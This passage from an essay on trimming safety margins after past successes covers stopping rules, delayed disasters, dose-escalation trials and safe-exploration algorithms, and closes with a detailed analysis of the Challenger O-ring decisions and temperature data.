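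The successes favor some priors over others, but not by much. The chance of getting safely to level 8 was 20 percent under the uniform prior and 56 percent under the heavy-tailed one, so reaching it favors the heavy-tailed prior by less than three to one. Someone who had given all three priors equal weight would now lean toward the heavy-tailed one, but would still put the risk of the next step at about 14 percent, up from 9.5 percent for the first. Whether success justifies boldness therefore depends mostly on what people had reason to believe about the limit before they started. A uniform prior makes sense if the strength of the material sets a ceiling on the limit, and a heavy-tailed one makes sense if people do not know even roughly how high the limit might be.

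The same problem arises when people predict how long something will last from how long it has lasted already. The astrophysicist Richard Gott proposed a rule for this and applied it to the musical *Cats* when it had been running for 3,885 days. The rule predicted with 95 percent confidence that the show would run for another 100 days to 415 years. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* shows that the rule amounts to assuming that the rate at which things end is inversely proportional to their age. If the rate were constant, a long run would be no reason to expect a longer future, so the reassuring part of Gott's forecast comes from this assumption.

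### Why old successes say little about a smaller margin

If a bridge's limit is fixed, then once one 12-tonne truck has crossed, more crossings at that weight add no evidence about whether a 14-tonne truck can cross. Real limits vary from day to day, as the shuttle joint's did with temperature, so repeated crossings do help to put an upper bound on the risk from 12-tonne trucks. They don't bound the risk from a 14-tonne truck, which is at least as high. Likewise, the 11.7 percent bound from the shuttle's record applies only to a 25th flight under the same conditions as the first 24. The record alone gives no upper bound for a flight with a smaller margin.

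The international standard IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronic systems, accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system used under identical conditions. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement & Statistical Evidence* (2021), Salako, Strigini and Zhao consider this too severe, because small changes rarely ruin a system's reliability. They would let old evidence count if there are good grounds to believe the new situation is no worse than the old one.

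Old evidence can lose most of its value even when the new situation is probably no more dangerous. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that has operated safely in winter and will now drive in summer. With an assumed 90 percent confidence that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 winter driving scenarios without a failure could replace only about 120 summer ones. Cutting a safety margin does not meet even this condition, because it makes the new situation more dangerous, or at best no safer.

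Success under harsh conditions is better evidence about mild conditions than the reverse. Salako and colleagues give the example of a stress test in which engineers include more of the demands most likely to cause a failure than everyday use would. If the system does well in the test, it should do at least as well in everyday use. Similarly, if a town has seen a 14-tonne truck cross its bridge safely, it has good reason to trust the bridge with 12 tonnes the next day.

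Engineers can sometimes predict how a system will behave with a smaller margin, but they need more than a count of successes. If they measure how far a bridge bends under 12 tonnes and understand why, they can calculate how it should behave under 14. Shuttle officials extrapolated without that understanding, and Feynman found that they did so for the main engines as well as the boosters.

The original rule for certifying the engines required two samples of a part to run without failure for twice as long as NASA intended to use it. Then blades in a fuel pump's turbine began to crack, with the earliest crack found after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA made 1,375 seconds the new limit. People who objected that this dropped the factor of two were told that one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without a crack, and that half of this was 1,900. Feynman pointed out that two other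 turbines had run at least as long and had 17 cracked blades between them. The crack used to set the limit could also have formed well before 1,375 seconds, since the previous inspection had been at 1,100. Later tests found cracks at 1,150 seconds.

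## When further probing pays, and when to stop

People can't tell from a clean record where the limit is, but they can still decide how far to go by comparing what they would gain from another step with what they might lose. If they make this comparison before they begin, they have a stopping rule, a condition under which they will cut the margin no further.

### A worked example

Suppose the limit is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and a planner must choose a level *x* at which to run the system. If the limit is above *x*, the system holds and the planner receives a gain of *Bx*. If it is not, the planner gains nothing and suffers a loss *D*. The chance that the limit is below *x* is simply *x*, so the expected value of aiming for that level is

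(1 − *x*)*Bx* − *xD*.

This is highest when

*x* = (*B* − *D*) / (2*B*).

If *D*, the loss from a disaster, is half of *B*, the planner should stop at 0.25 and has a one in four chance of disaster. If *D* is at least as large as *B*, the planner should never start. Even if *D* is zero, the planner should stop at 0.5, because crossing the limit still forfeits the gain.

The planner stops because both the risk and the stakes grow as the level rises. Each extra unit of level is worth *B*. At the start, the planner risks losing only *D*, which is half of *B*. At a level of 0.25, the planner could also lose the 0.25*B* already secured, for a total of 0.75*B*. The risk of the next step, per unit, has also risen from 1 to 1/0.75. The expected loss per unit is therefore 0.75*B* × 1/0.75 = *B*, which equals the gain, so another step is no longer worth taking.

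The best level does not rise as successes come in. A planner who has safely reached 0.2 and repeats the calculation gets 0.25 again, because the original plan already allowed for reaching 0.2 safely. Anyone who goes past 0.25 needs some other reason, such as new evidence that the material is stronger than expected.

If 100 planners run separate systems of this kind and all follow the rule, about 25 will have a disaster, even though the rule is sensible. The outcome alone therefore does not prove whether the probing was rational. A planner who pushes on to 0.5 avoids disaster half the time, although the expected value of that plan is zero, the same as for never starting.

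The other 75 or so planners stop at 0.25 and never have an accident. Starbuck and Milliken's account has no such stopping point, and in this example all 100 planners would eventually pass the limit if they made a further cut after every success.

Where a planner should stop depends heavily on the prior. If each unit of level is worth *B* and a disaster means a loss of 5*B*, the three priors compared earlier give different answers. Under the uniform prior, the planner should stop at 2.5. Under the exponential prior, the best level is 5, and the chance of disaster on the way there is about 39 percent. Under the heavy-tailed prior, the calculation gives no stopping point, because at every level the expected gain from one more small step exceeds the expected loss.

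This last case comes close to the process that Starbuck and Milliken described. Each step passes a correct cost-benefit test, yet a planner who keeps taking them never stops to collect the gain and is certain to cross the limit eventually. The planner therefore needs a plan for the whole series as well as a test for each step. In practice the gains usually run out, because an airline cannot save more on greasing a screw than it was spending. Once the gains level off, even a planner with the heavy-tailed prior has a best place to stop.

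### Staying at a level that has proved safe

Economists have worked on this problem since 1976, when Murray Kemp asked how someone should eat a cake of unknown size. Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel later applied the idea to natural resources, such as groundwater that seawater will spoil if people pump too much. They found that the best place to stop depends on where people start. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) proves this result under weaker assumptions.

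Further probing is worth the risk below a certain level. Above some higher level, people would want to cut back even if no disaster were possible, because of everyday harms such as pollution damage. Between the two levels, they should stay where they are.

In the worked example, a planner who takes over a system that has already run safely at 0.4 should therefore leave it there. Going further is not worth the risk, and returning to 0.25 would give up part of the gain without making the system safer. This is true even if the previous planner was reckless to go to 0.4.

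The advice assumes that people control the level exactly, that the limit does not move, and that disaster follows immediately when they cross it. *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points* (Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption of exact control. In its model, someone draws on reserves that also rise and fall by chance, and the system tips if the reserves fall to an unknown level. It can tip only when the reserves reach a record low, but bad luck can take them there even if no one decides to extract more. An operator who changes nothing may therefore still be probing the limit, as NASA was when it launched Challenger on an unusually cold morning.

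### When harm appears late

Liski and Salanié drop the assumption that disaster follows at once. Their example is Greenland's ice sheet, which may melt irreversibly above some unknown temperature. Because the ice responds slowly, the world could already have passed that temperature without anyone being able to tell.

In Liski and Salanié's model, crossing the limit triggers a disaster that strikes only after a random delay. The planner can observe the disaster but not the trigger. Their term "the legacy of the past" means the probability that past steps have already triggered a disaster, given that none has yet struck.

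Suppose the planner in the worked example moves straight to 0.25, and a triggered disaster takes five years on average to appear, with the same chance of striking in every year that remains. Immediately after the move, the legacy is 25 percent. After *t* quiet years it is

0.25e^(−*t*/5) / (0.75 + 0.25e^(−*t*/5)).

This comes to about 21 percent after one year, 11 percent after five and 4 percent after ten. Two organizations can therefore operate at the same level with equally clean records but face very different dangers if one reached that level ten years ago and the other last year. The remaining danger is greatest after a recent series of cuts made in quick succession.

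Liski and Salanié show that a larger legacy can call for either more caution or less, depending on whether retreating would reduce the damage from a disaster. They compare two levels, which might be called the clean-slate level and the doomed level. The clean-slate level is where the planner would stop probing if certain that no disaster was under way. The doomed level is where the planner would choose to be if certain that one was.

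The two levels come from a single condition. The planner should stop when the gain from one more unit equals

*k* × [(1 − *π*) × *r* × *H* + *π* × *H*′].

Here *π* is the legacy, *r* is the next-step risk per unit, *H* is the harm a disaster would do at the present level, and *H*′ is how much that harm grows with each further unit. The factor *k*, between 0 and 1, discounts the harm because it comes later. The part with *r* covers the danger of triggering a disaster, which matters only if none is under way. The part with *H*′ covers the danger of making an existing one worse. Setting *π* to zero gives the clean-slate level, and setting it to one gives the doomed level.

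One of Liski and Salanié's two theorems covers the case in which retreating does little good, so the doomed level is above the clean-slate level. If the planner starts low enough, the best policy never retreats and settles between the two levels. A larger legacy at the time of stopping goes with a higher final level, because a planner who expects to lose everything soon has reason to enjoy the benefits while they last. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism. In their simulation of an epidemic that might overwhelm the health system, the clean-slate level of infection is 50 and the doomed level is 110. Starting from 32, a planner who inherits a larger legacy lets infections rise further. In their simple model of carbon emissions, a planner whose initial legacy exceeds a critical value never stops emitting, which makes the catastrophe certain.

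The other theorem covers the case where a disaster does much more harm at a high level, so the doomed level is below the clean-slate level. A planner with a large enough legacy should then retreat and wait. The legacy shrinks as quiet time passes, and the planner can gradually return. The final level is the higher of the clean-slate level and the highest level reached before planning began. This holds as long as the best policy does not go so far that disaster is certain or that ordinary costs make a lower level better. A larger legacy makes the retreat deeper or longer but does not change the final level. When the simulated epidemic starts at 230 infections, the planner imposes a complete lockdown, relaxes it as the danger fades, and eventually allows infections to return to 230.

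Liski and Salanié illustrate the delay with a skater on thin ice. Going further from shore is more fun, but the ice gets thinner. The first crack is the trigger, but the skater falls in only later, when the ice breaks. Suppose the skater cannot hear the crack. If falling in is far worse a long way from shore, a skater who has just crossed a doubtful stretch should turn back and see whether the ice holds. But if falling in is equally bad everywhere, turning back gives up the fun without making the fall less harmful.

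The argument for fatalism is valid but easy to abuse. It requires a good estimate of the legacy and good reason to think that retreat would not help, and people who profit from continuing have a motive to claim they have both. Liski and Salanié suggest that Sweden's lenient policy early in the Covid-19 pandemic reflected a belief that the virus could no longer be contained, while Finland and Norway still hoped to prevent the worst. This reading is plausible, but it does not test the model, since a government's beliefs about its legacy are hard to observe.

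In the model, the best policy can also be to pause between steps and resume later, because harm appears only after a delay. Each year without harm is evidence that the last step was safe, whereas if crossing the limit caused immediate disaster, waiting at the present level would teach the planner nothing. How long to wait depends on how long harm usually takes to appear. An organization that does not know this cannot judge how strong the evidence from a year without harm is.

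### Who bears the loss

Under the stopping rule, a planner who receives the whole gain but bears only part of the loss should probe further than one who bears all of it. Suppose *D* equals *B*, so that society as a whole should not probe at all. Even if it estimates every risk correctly, a company that would bear only a fifth of *D* should, from its own point of view, go to 0.4 and accept a 40 percent chance of disaster.

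In *Threatening Thresholds?*, Diekert (2015) studied several users of a shared resource that collapses if their total use exceeds an unknown limit. Each user keeps any extra they take, but a collapse hurts everyone. In one example, the limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and no level of use is known to be safe. A single planner acting for all the users would use about 0.42. Five users acting separately would use a total of 0.75, which raises the chance of collapse from about 42 to 75 percent. Ten users would take everything and be certain to destroy the resource. Diekert used an unrealistically high discount rate to make these differences easy to see, so the direction of the effect matters more than its size.

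The threat of collapse can also restrain people. If the users already have a valuable level they know is safe, each has a lot to lose, and they may all hold back without a binding agreement. But they can also end up worse off, with each taking as much as possible because they expect the others to do the same. If they probe too far together but avoid a collapse, they should stay at the new level, for the same reason that the planner who inherited 0.4 should.

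Competition has a different effect when the loss falls on whoever crosses the limit. In Chen (2020), *A revision game of experimentation on a common threshold*, firms save money by lowering a costly action, and any firm that goes below an unknown common threshold suffers a breakdown and drops out. The firms cut gradually and eventually level off, and they cut more slowly when there are more of them. Each firm has reason to let others go first, since a competitor's breakdown reveals something about the threshold without harming the remaining firms. More patient firms end up closer to the threshold, probably because they value a lasting saving more. Chen also considers breakdowns that harm other firms, which create competing incentives.

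Whether organizations probe too boldly therefore depends on who would bear the losses from a failure, as well as on competition. Rivals may wait for one another if each would bear its own losses, but they may rush if they would share them. Judging an organization's choices requires knowing what its managers, customers and neighbors would each lose.

### Small steps need a signal

Taking smaller steps does not reduce the total risk in the worked example, although people who cut a margin often cite small steps as reassurance. A planner who goes from 0 to 0.25 in one step has a 25 percent chance of crossing the limit, and so does one who takes 25 steps of 0.01. Diekert compares users of the shared resource to people walking toward a cliff in the dark, who learn only that they have not yet fallen. For this case Diekert proves the stronger result that if probing is worthwhile at all, it is best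 to do all of it at once, because the benefits then start sooner.

Diekert found that this still holds when the collapse comes after a delay. Liski and Salanié's planner may instead retreat and return, but only because a lower level reduces the harm. In Diekert's basic model, the resource collapses completely whatever the level, so retreating gains nothing.

Small steps are useful when going slightly too far does less damage than going much too far. Diekert cites Rafael Rob's 1991 model of firms that build capacity without knowing how much customers will buy. The more a firm overbuilds, the more it loses, so it does better to expand gradually. Small steps also help when warning signs appear near the limit, before any disaster. Drug trials and some computer algorithms depend on such signs.

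### Raising the dose of a drug

Early trials of a new drug aim to find the highest dose that patients can tolerate. *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Losalka and Scarlett, 2022) notes that for many drugs that kill cancer cells, both benefit and harm increase with the dose. A doctor therefore has a reason to raise the dose after every success, much like a manager who sees spare strength in a bridge.

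A simple procedure called the 3+3 design limits this. Doctors give three patients the same dose. If none has a serious reaction, the next group receives a higher dose. If one does, the doctors treat three more patients at the same dose and raise it only if none of those three has a serious reaction. Otherwise they stop raising the dose.

If each patient has a chance *p* of a serious reaction, the dose goes up with probability

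(1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)⁵.

The first part is the chance that none of the first three patients reacts. The second is the chance that exactly one of them reacts and none of the next three does.

| True rate of serious reactions | No reaction in the first three | One reaction, then none in the next three | Chance that the dose rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72.9% | 17.7% | 91% |
| 30% | 34.3% | 15.1% | 49% |
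| 50% | 12.5% | 4.7% | 17% |

Each decision uses very little evidence. If three patients have no reaction, the true reaction rate could still be as high as 63 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. At a dose that seriously harms 30 percent of patients, the design is about as likely to go higher as to stop. It is more reliable over a series of doses, because a trial that wrongly passes one dangerous dose must still pass the next. If three successive doses have true reaction rates of 10, 30 and 50 percent, the chance of going beyond the third is only about 8 percent.

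The design works because serious reactions become more common as the dose rises, and a few of them can stop the trial before many more patients receive too much. The patients who react still suffer real harm, and their reactions must appear in time to serve as a warning. If a reaction takes months to appear and the doctors wait only weeks before raising the dose, they build up the kind of legacy that Liski and Salanié describe.

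Losalka and Scarlett developed a more flexible procedure for trials in which the safe dose differs between patients. It estimates how harmful each dose would be for each type of patient, with a margin for uncertainty. It then tries doses at which the estimated harm plus this margin just reaches the permitted limit. When little is known about a type of patient, the margin is wide, so the dose stays low. The procedure assumes that harm never falls as the dose rises and that the lowest dose is safe for everyone.

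### Algorithms that explore safely

Engineers face a similar problem when they tune a machine by trial and error. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues proposed an algorithm for this, called SafeOpt, in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015). It looks for the best setting while trying to avoid any whose measured performance would fall below a safety threshold.

SafeOpt needs at least one setting already known to be safe, because otherwise the first trial could be unsafe. Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost*, give the example of a robot arm that must reach a target without hitting an obstacle. A setting at which the arm barely moves can serve as the starting point, even though it is useless for the task.

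The algorithm also needs confidence bounds because measurements are noisy. For each setting, it calculates a range that very probably contains the true value, then uses the pessimistic end of that range to check whether the setting is safe.

Finally, it needs a smoothness assumption, which limits how fast safety can change from one setting to the next. Without this, a safe result at one setting would give no information about the setting beside it.

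Suppose the robot arm must stay at least 2 centimeters from the obstacle, and each unit of speed can reduce the clearance by at most 2 centimeters. At speed 3, engineers are confident that the clearance is at least 9 centimeters. They have 7 centimeters to spare, so they can safely try any speed up to 6.5. If the clearance at 6.5 is at least 6 centimeters, they can go up to 8.5. If the clearance at 8.5 is at least 3 centimeters, they can go only to 9. The permitted steps shrink from 3.5 units to 2 and then to 0.5 because the confirmed clearance gets closer to the 2-centimeter minimum.

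From the settings it can show to be safe, SafeOpt selects those that might be the best or might help to enlarge the known safe region. It then tries the one whose outcome is most uncertain, which is not always the boldest. Baumann and colleagues' version, which needs less computing power, stops when the safe region has stopped growing and the remaining uncertainty is small enough. If the assumptions hold, this version very probably never tries an unsafe setting and ends close to the best setting it can safely reach. A better setting may exist on the far side of an unsafe region, but the algorithm will not cross that region to find it.

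These guarantees hold only if their assumptions do. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) reported that, as far as they knew, everyone who had implemented SafeOpt or one of its variants had replaced the proper confidence bounds with rules of thumb, which removed the safety guarantee. They did so for practical reasons: the proper bounds can be so cautious that the algorithm never explores, and they depend on a measure of smoothness that is very hard to know in advance. Fiedler and colleagues proposed a version whose safety depends instead on the maximum rate of change, as in the robot example. Baumann and colleagues consider that rate more intuitive and note that engineers can estimate it from data.

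Estimating it from data brings back part of the original problem, because the data come from settings that people have already tried, and safety may fall off much faster just beyond them.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) shows that a learning algorithm must make some assumption about untried actions. If one untried action brings unlimited benefit, another brings unlimited harm, and nothing distinguishes them, the algorithm can only guess. The paper then considers a system that can either act or do nothing, assuming that doing nothing is always safe and that similar situations give similar results. Even then, a system that always acts in the first situation it meets can have an infinite expected loss. If every situation it meets is very unlike the one in which it is known to work, it cannot learn safely and should do nothing.

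### What a warning is worth

Both the 3+3 design and SafeOpt need a warning signal before disaster. In the drug trial, the signal is a serious reaction in a few patients. In the robot example, it is the shrinking clearance, which engineers can measure long before the arm hits anything.

Suppose the worked example included such a signal, a reliable warning that appears as soon as the system comes within 0.1 of its limit. The planner could then move up in very small steps and stop at the warning, gaining about 0.4*B* on average with no disasters. Without the warning, and with *D* at half of *B*, the best plan gains only about 0.06*B* on average and ends in disaster a quarter of the time. With the warning, step size matters a great deal, because a planner who moves up by 0.2 at a time can jump straight over it.

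A warning has this value only if people stop when they see it. The 3+3 design therefore states in advance which results will end the dose increases, so if two of the first three patients have serious reactions, the doctors cannot decide afterwards that two is acceptable. NASA had no such rule for its eroded seals. Some AI companies try to set similar rules by publishing thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

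## The Challenger launches read as a series of experiments

Starbuck and Milliken's account fits the shuttle best where people chose to give up part of a safety margin to gain something, such as a heavier payload or an extra flight. It fits less well where people discovered that a margin was smaller than they had believed and flew anyway, accepting an unplanned flaw or damage. The table sorts the main steps between 1977 and 1986 by this distinction, using dates and figures from the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident.

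| Step | Reason given | What people observed | What they concluded | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–80: NASA keeps the joint design, adding shims and larger rings | Careful assembly would keep the rings tight, and a similar rocket was reliable | The joint opened by up to 0.052 inches under pressure, but seven test firings showed no ring damage | The joint was safe to fly | Accepted flaw |
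| November 1981: flights continue after the first erosion | Holes in the putty had let gas through | A ring had lost 0.053 inches | Nobody raised it at the top-level review before the next flight | Accepted damage |
| July 1982: the shuttle becomes "operational" after four flights | Routine, economical access to space | All four flights had returned | NASA could fly more often | Chosen cut |
| December 1982 to March 1983: NASA reclassifies the joint as lacking a reliable backup, then waives the rule requiring one | The second ring would still work in most cases | The second ring could lose its seal once pressure passed 40 percent of the maximum | One ring was enough | Accepted flaw |
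| From April 1983: lighter casings, then more thrust | Heavier payloads | Heat marks on rings in both nozzles on the first flight with lighter casings | Nobody raised them at the next flight's review | Chosen cut |
| November 1983 to February 1984: leak-test pressure rises to 200 pounds per square inch | Putty could hide a faulty ring | Damage to field joints rose from one flight in nine to more than half | Finding faulty rings mattered more than avoiding holes in the putty | Safeguard that may have backfired |
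| March 1984: NASA accepts erosion of up to 0.090 inches | A ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in the laboratory | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Some erosion was acceptable | Accepted damage |
| 1984–86: flights rise from five in 1984 to nine in 1985, with 15 planned for 1986 | Commitments to customers and a lower cost per flight | Spare parts and training time ran short | The schedule stood | Chosen cut |
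| February 1985: flights continue after a launch at 53°F | Such cold was rare, and the second ring had held | Hot gas had passed the primary ring in two field joints | The risk was acceptable | Accepted damage |
| July 1985: flights continue after a nozzle ring fails | A stronger leak test would catch such rings | The primary ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and the second had lost 0.032 | Marshall imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for every flight | Accepted damage |
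| January 1986: *Challenger* launches with its joints at about 31°F | The evidence about cold was inconclusive | The joint failed | NASA had to redesign the joint | Jump beyond experience |

### Cuts that somebody chose

Four successful flights are very weak evidence of safety, since at the 95 percent confidence level they rule out only a failure risk above about 53 percent per flight. NASA nevertheless reduced crew protection after the first four shuttle flights. Those flights each carried two astronauts in ejection seats, which the Commission noted gave only limited protection while the boosters were burning. Later, larger crews had no way to escape a failing booster.

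NASA also relaxed its reporting rules. *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall that disputes much of the Commission's interpretation of the accident, says that from 1983 the center no longer had to report problems with hardware that was solely its responsibility, except for the most critical parts. But when Marshall imposed its launch constraint in 1985, the program's managers in Houston apparently never heard about it.

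As the flight rate rose, people had less time to prepare and check their work, which reduced another kind of safety margin. An early plan had called for a mission every week, and in 1985 NASA was still aiming for 24 a year by 1990. The Commission found that the two crew simulators could support only 12 to 15 flights a year, and that many contract employees at the Kennedy Space Center worked 72 hours a week or more. On 6 January 1986, the shuttle *Columbia* lost liquid oxygen less than five minutes before a planned liftoff. Investigators named fatigue and shift work as major causes of this serious incident.

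These steps resemble margin fine-tuning, and the Commission suggested that past success had helped managers forget that the shuttle was still in development. But NASA had promised routine, economical flights before the first launch. It would probably have raised the flight rate even if success had not made it much more confident, so the pressures in Rasmussen's model explain these steps at least in part.

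The lighter casings and higher thrust most resembled the bridge example, in which heavier trucks cross an unchanged bridge. The joint opened because the case walls bulged outward under pressure, so higher pressure inside the motor should have opened it further. In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall listed greater pressure among the causes of heat damage to the rings, but nobody has shown how much the added pressure contributed to the accident.

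### Damage that nobody planned

Most decisions about the joint itself were of the other kind. In the 1977 pressure test, Thiokol pressurized and depressurized the same case 20 times, and the rings leaked only in the last few cycles. Its engineers concluded that repeated squeezing had damaged the rubber, which would not happen in a single launch. This was a reasonable hypothesis, but Thiokol scheduled no further test specifically to find out how the joint behaved. When another case leaked in 1978, the company gave the same explanation.

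Marshall's managers gave more weight to the full test firings, in which no joint leaked. These firings were gentler than a launch because the motors lay on their sides and engineers crawled inside after assembly to pack extra putty into any gaps. On the launch pad, nobody could fill such gaps, through which hot gas might reach a ring.

In 1980 a NASA review committee asked for firings with the propellant at temperatures from 40 to 90 degrees Fahrenheit (4 to 32 Celsius), and for a burst test with one of the two rings removed. NASA replied that its completed and planned tests met the purpose of these requests. The proposed tests would have been experiments in the ordinary sense, because engineers would have deliberately changed one condition without risking a crew.

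Once rings began to erode in flight, officials stopped requiring zero erosion and set a numerical limit instead. How much margin this left depended on which numbers they compared. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, told the Commission that a ring had sealed with 0.125 inches missing, while the worst erosion in a field joint had been 0.053 inches. The first figure is nearly two and a half times the second. Alton Keel, the Commission's executive director, replied that earlier reviews had relied on the gap between the predicted maximum of 0.090 inches and the tested 0.095, a margin of about 5 percent.

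The nozzle ring that failed in April 1985 had lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum and more than any ring had lost in the tests Mulloy cited. He explained that the maximum applied only if the primary ring sealed, and this one never had. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, argued that a wrong prediction for the nozzle should have made engineers doubt the same kind of analysis for the field joints. Mulloy answered that the engineers had blamed a weak leak test at the nozzle, and that the field joints already had the stronger test. *Power to Explore* quotes a later interview in which he said that if engineers had made one fatal error of judgment, it was accepting this damage.

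In margin fine-tuning, success leads people to trim the system. Here officials mostly left the joint's basic design alone and relaxed their standard for judging it. Success made this easier because each safe return seemed to justify the new standard. Even erosion could be reassuring, since it usually meant that the ring had sealed despite the damage. But NASA and Thiokol were deciding whether to accept erosion they had already seen, rather than trying something to see what would happen, as experimenters do.

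### What the flights could teach

NASA recovered nearly all the boosters from the sea, so engineers could take the joints apart and measure the damage to each O-ring. They could therefore find warning signs even after a safe flight, an advantage few organizations have when they cut a safety margin.

They had trouble interpreting these measurements because so much changed at once. The maker of the original putty had stopped producing it, so in the summer of 1983 NASA switched to one that was harder to pack into the joint and gave less protection from heat. Lighter casings, higher thrust and the stronger leak test arrived within about a year of each other.

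The leak test appears to have contributed to the damage, especially at the nozzle. The share of flights with damaged nozzle rings was 12 percent when engineers tested at 50 pounds per square inch, 56 percent at 100 and 88 percent at 200. Witnesses from Thiokol and NASA told the Commission they had known that blowing more holes in the putty could increase erosion.

The evidence for the field joints is weaker. *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* (1988), by the Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit, analyzed how often the joints' primary rings eroded on 23 flights. After accounting for temperature, it found no statistically significant effect of leak-test pressure. With so few flights, the analysis could easily have missed a real effect, and Thiokol's tests had shown how holes in the putty could lead to erosion. But the flight record alone could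 not show how much of the damage came from the leak test.

A 1985 bench test showed the effect of cold more clearly. Thiokol squeezed an O-ring between metal plates, then moved the plates apart at roughly the speed the joint opened. At 100°F (38°C) the rubber stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F (24°C) it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F (10°C) it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes.

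The test measured only how well the rubber sprang back. In a launch, gas pressure also pushes a ring into place, which helps explain why joints had sealed at 75°F. But the test showed, without risking a crew, that cold slowed the rings. Thiokol's engineers asked for more tests of this kind in September 1985. On 13 January 1986 one of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, noted in his log that the tests were now scheduled for that month.

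### The night before the launch

The coldest previous launch, in January 1985, took place with the joints at 53°F (12°C), only 4 degrees colder than the record before it. *Challenger*'s joints would now be at about 31°F (−1°C), 22 degrees colder than the 1985 launch. This was a large jump, given that the joint temperatures of all earlier launches covered a range of only 28 degrees, from 53°F to 81°F.

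Engineers at Thiokol's plant in Utah heard the forecast at about 2:30 p.m. Florida time on 27 January. In the main teleconference, which began at about 8:45 p.m., they presented the history of ring damage and the results of their tests. Boisjoly had inspected the boosters from the 53-degree flight and found the grease between the rings "jet black" from hot gas. He argued that colder, harder rings would take longer to seal, and that by then the joint might have opened too far for the second ring to take over.

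The Commission heard that NASA's managers asked Boisjoly to quantify this concern, and he could not. Someone also pointed out that gas had passed the rings on a flight at 75°F in October 1985. Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had left much more soot. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, then said the company recommended not launching below 53°F.

George Hardy, by then deputy director of science and engineering at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that no rule set a minimum temperature for the joints. He thought Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it, and that NASA might then have to wait until April.

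Mulloy also had some reason to doubt that 53 degrees was a limit. Test motors had fired without ring damage at 40, 45 and 49 degrees, and a ring in a laboratory device had sealed twice at 30 degrees. These results were weaker than they looked, because engineers had smoothed the putty in the test motors and the laboratory device was not a real joint.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. The senior manager present, Jerald Mason, told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers then made the decision, concluding that the primary ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far, and that the second ring was in position to seal if the primary ring did not.

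At about 11 o'clock, Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. About half an hour later, Mulloy and his superior called Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program's manager in Houston, about the weather facing the booster recovery ships. They did not mention Thiokol's concern about the rings.

Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening it was trying to prove that it was not ready. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Mulloy denied directing them to reconsider, and Mason said that Marshall's remarks had made little difference to him.

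Whatever the motive, nobody could have met the new burden of proof. Feynman pointed out at the hearings that even on the fatal flight, five of the six field joints did not fail. An engineer who claimed that a cold joint would always leak would have been wrong. The engineers could reasonably say only that the risk was higher by an unknown amount.

### What the temperature record showed

That evening's discussion relied on a plot of the seven flights on which heat had damaged field-joint rings. Temperatures for those flights ranged from 53 to 75 degrees, and the damage showed no obvious trend with temperature. The participants had left out every flight without damage because they believed those flights gave no information about the effect of cold.

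Including the undamaged flights made the pattern much clearer. Damage had occurred on all four flights at 63 degrees or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66 degrees or above. If damage had occurred on seven of the 24 flights at random, the four coldest would all have been damaged only about once in 300 times.

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, analyzed data from the 23 earlier flights whose boosters NASA had recovered, each with six field joints. They used logistic regression, which estimates how the probability of an event changes with some condition, to relate joint damage to joint temperature. They modeled both the number of damaged joints per flight and whether a flight had any damage, and found strong evidence that cold made damage more likely.

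They then estimated that a field joint had at least a 13 percent chance of failing catastrophically at 31°F. Waiting until the joints reached 60°F (16°C) would have reduced that to about 2 percent, which is still too high for the joint to be considered safe.

The 1988 committee used the same kind of model, and its published figures show how the calculation works. For a joint at temperature *t* in degrees Fahrenheit, with the leak test at 200 pounds per square inch, it estimated the probability *p* that the primary ring would erode from

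ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = 8.3 − 0.17*t*.

This gives about 1 percent at 75 degrees, 33 percent at 53 and 95 percent at 31. The 33 percent figure matches the flight at 53 degrees, on which two of the six rings eroded.

Erosion alone would not destroy a shuttle. Hot gas also had to pass the eroded ring, which had happened in 7 of 24 cases, and damage the second ring, which had happened in 2 of those 7. Finally, the second ring had to fail, and before *Challenger* this had never happened. If *q* is the unknown chance of that last event, the estimated risk for one joint at 31 degrees is 0.95 × 7/24 × 2/7 × *q*, or about 0.08*q*. The chance that at least one of the six joints fails is then

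1 − (1 − 0.08*q*)⁶.

The result depends heavily on *q*, for which the flights provided no direct estimate. If the damaged second ring fails one time in four, the committee's 90 percent interval for the risk to the mission is about 1 to 12 percent. Boisjoly wrote in July 1985 that if a field joint behaved like the failed nozzle joint, its success would be a "jump ball". With even odds, the interval is about 2 to 22 percent.

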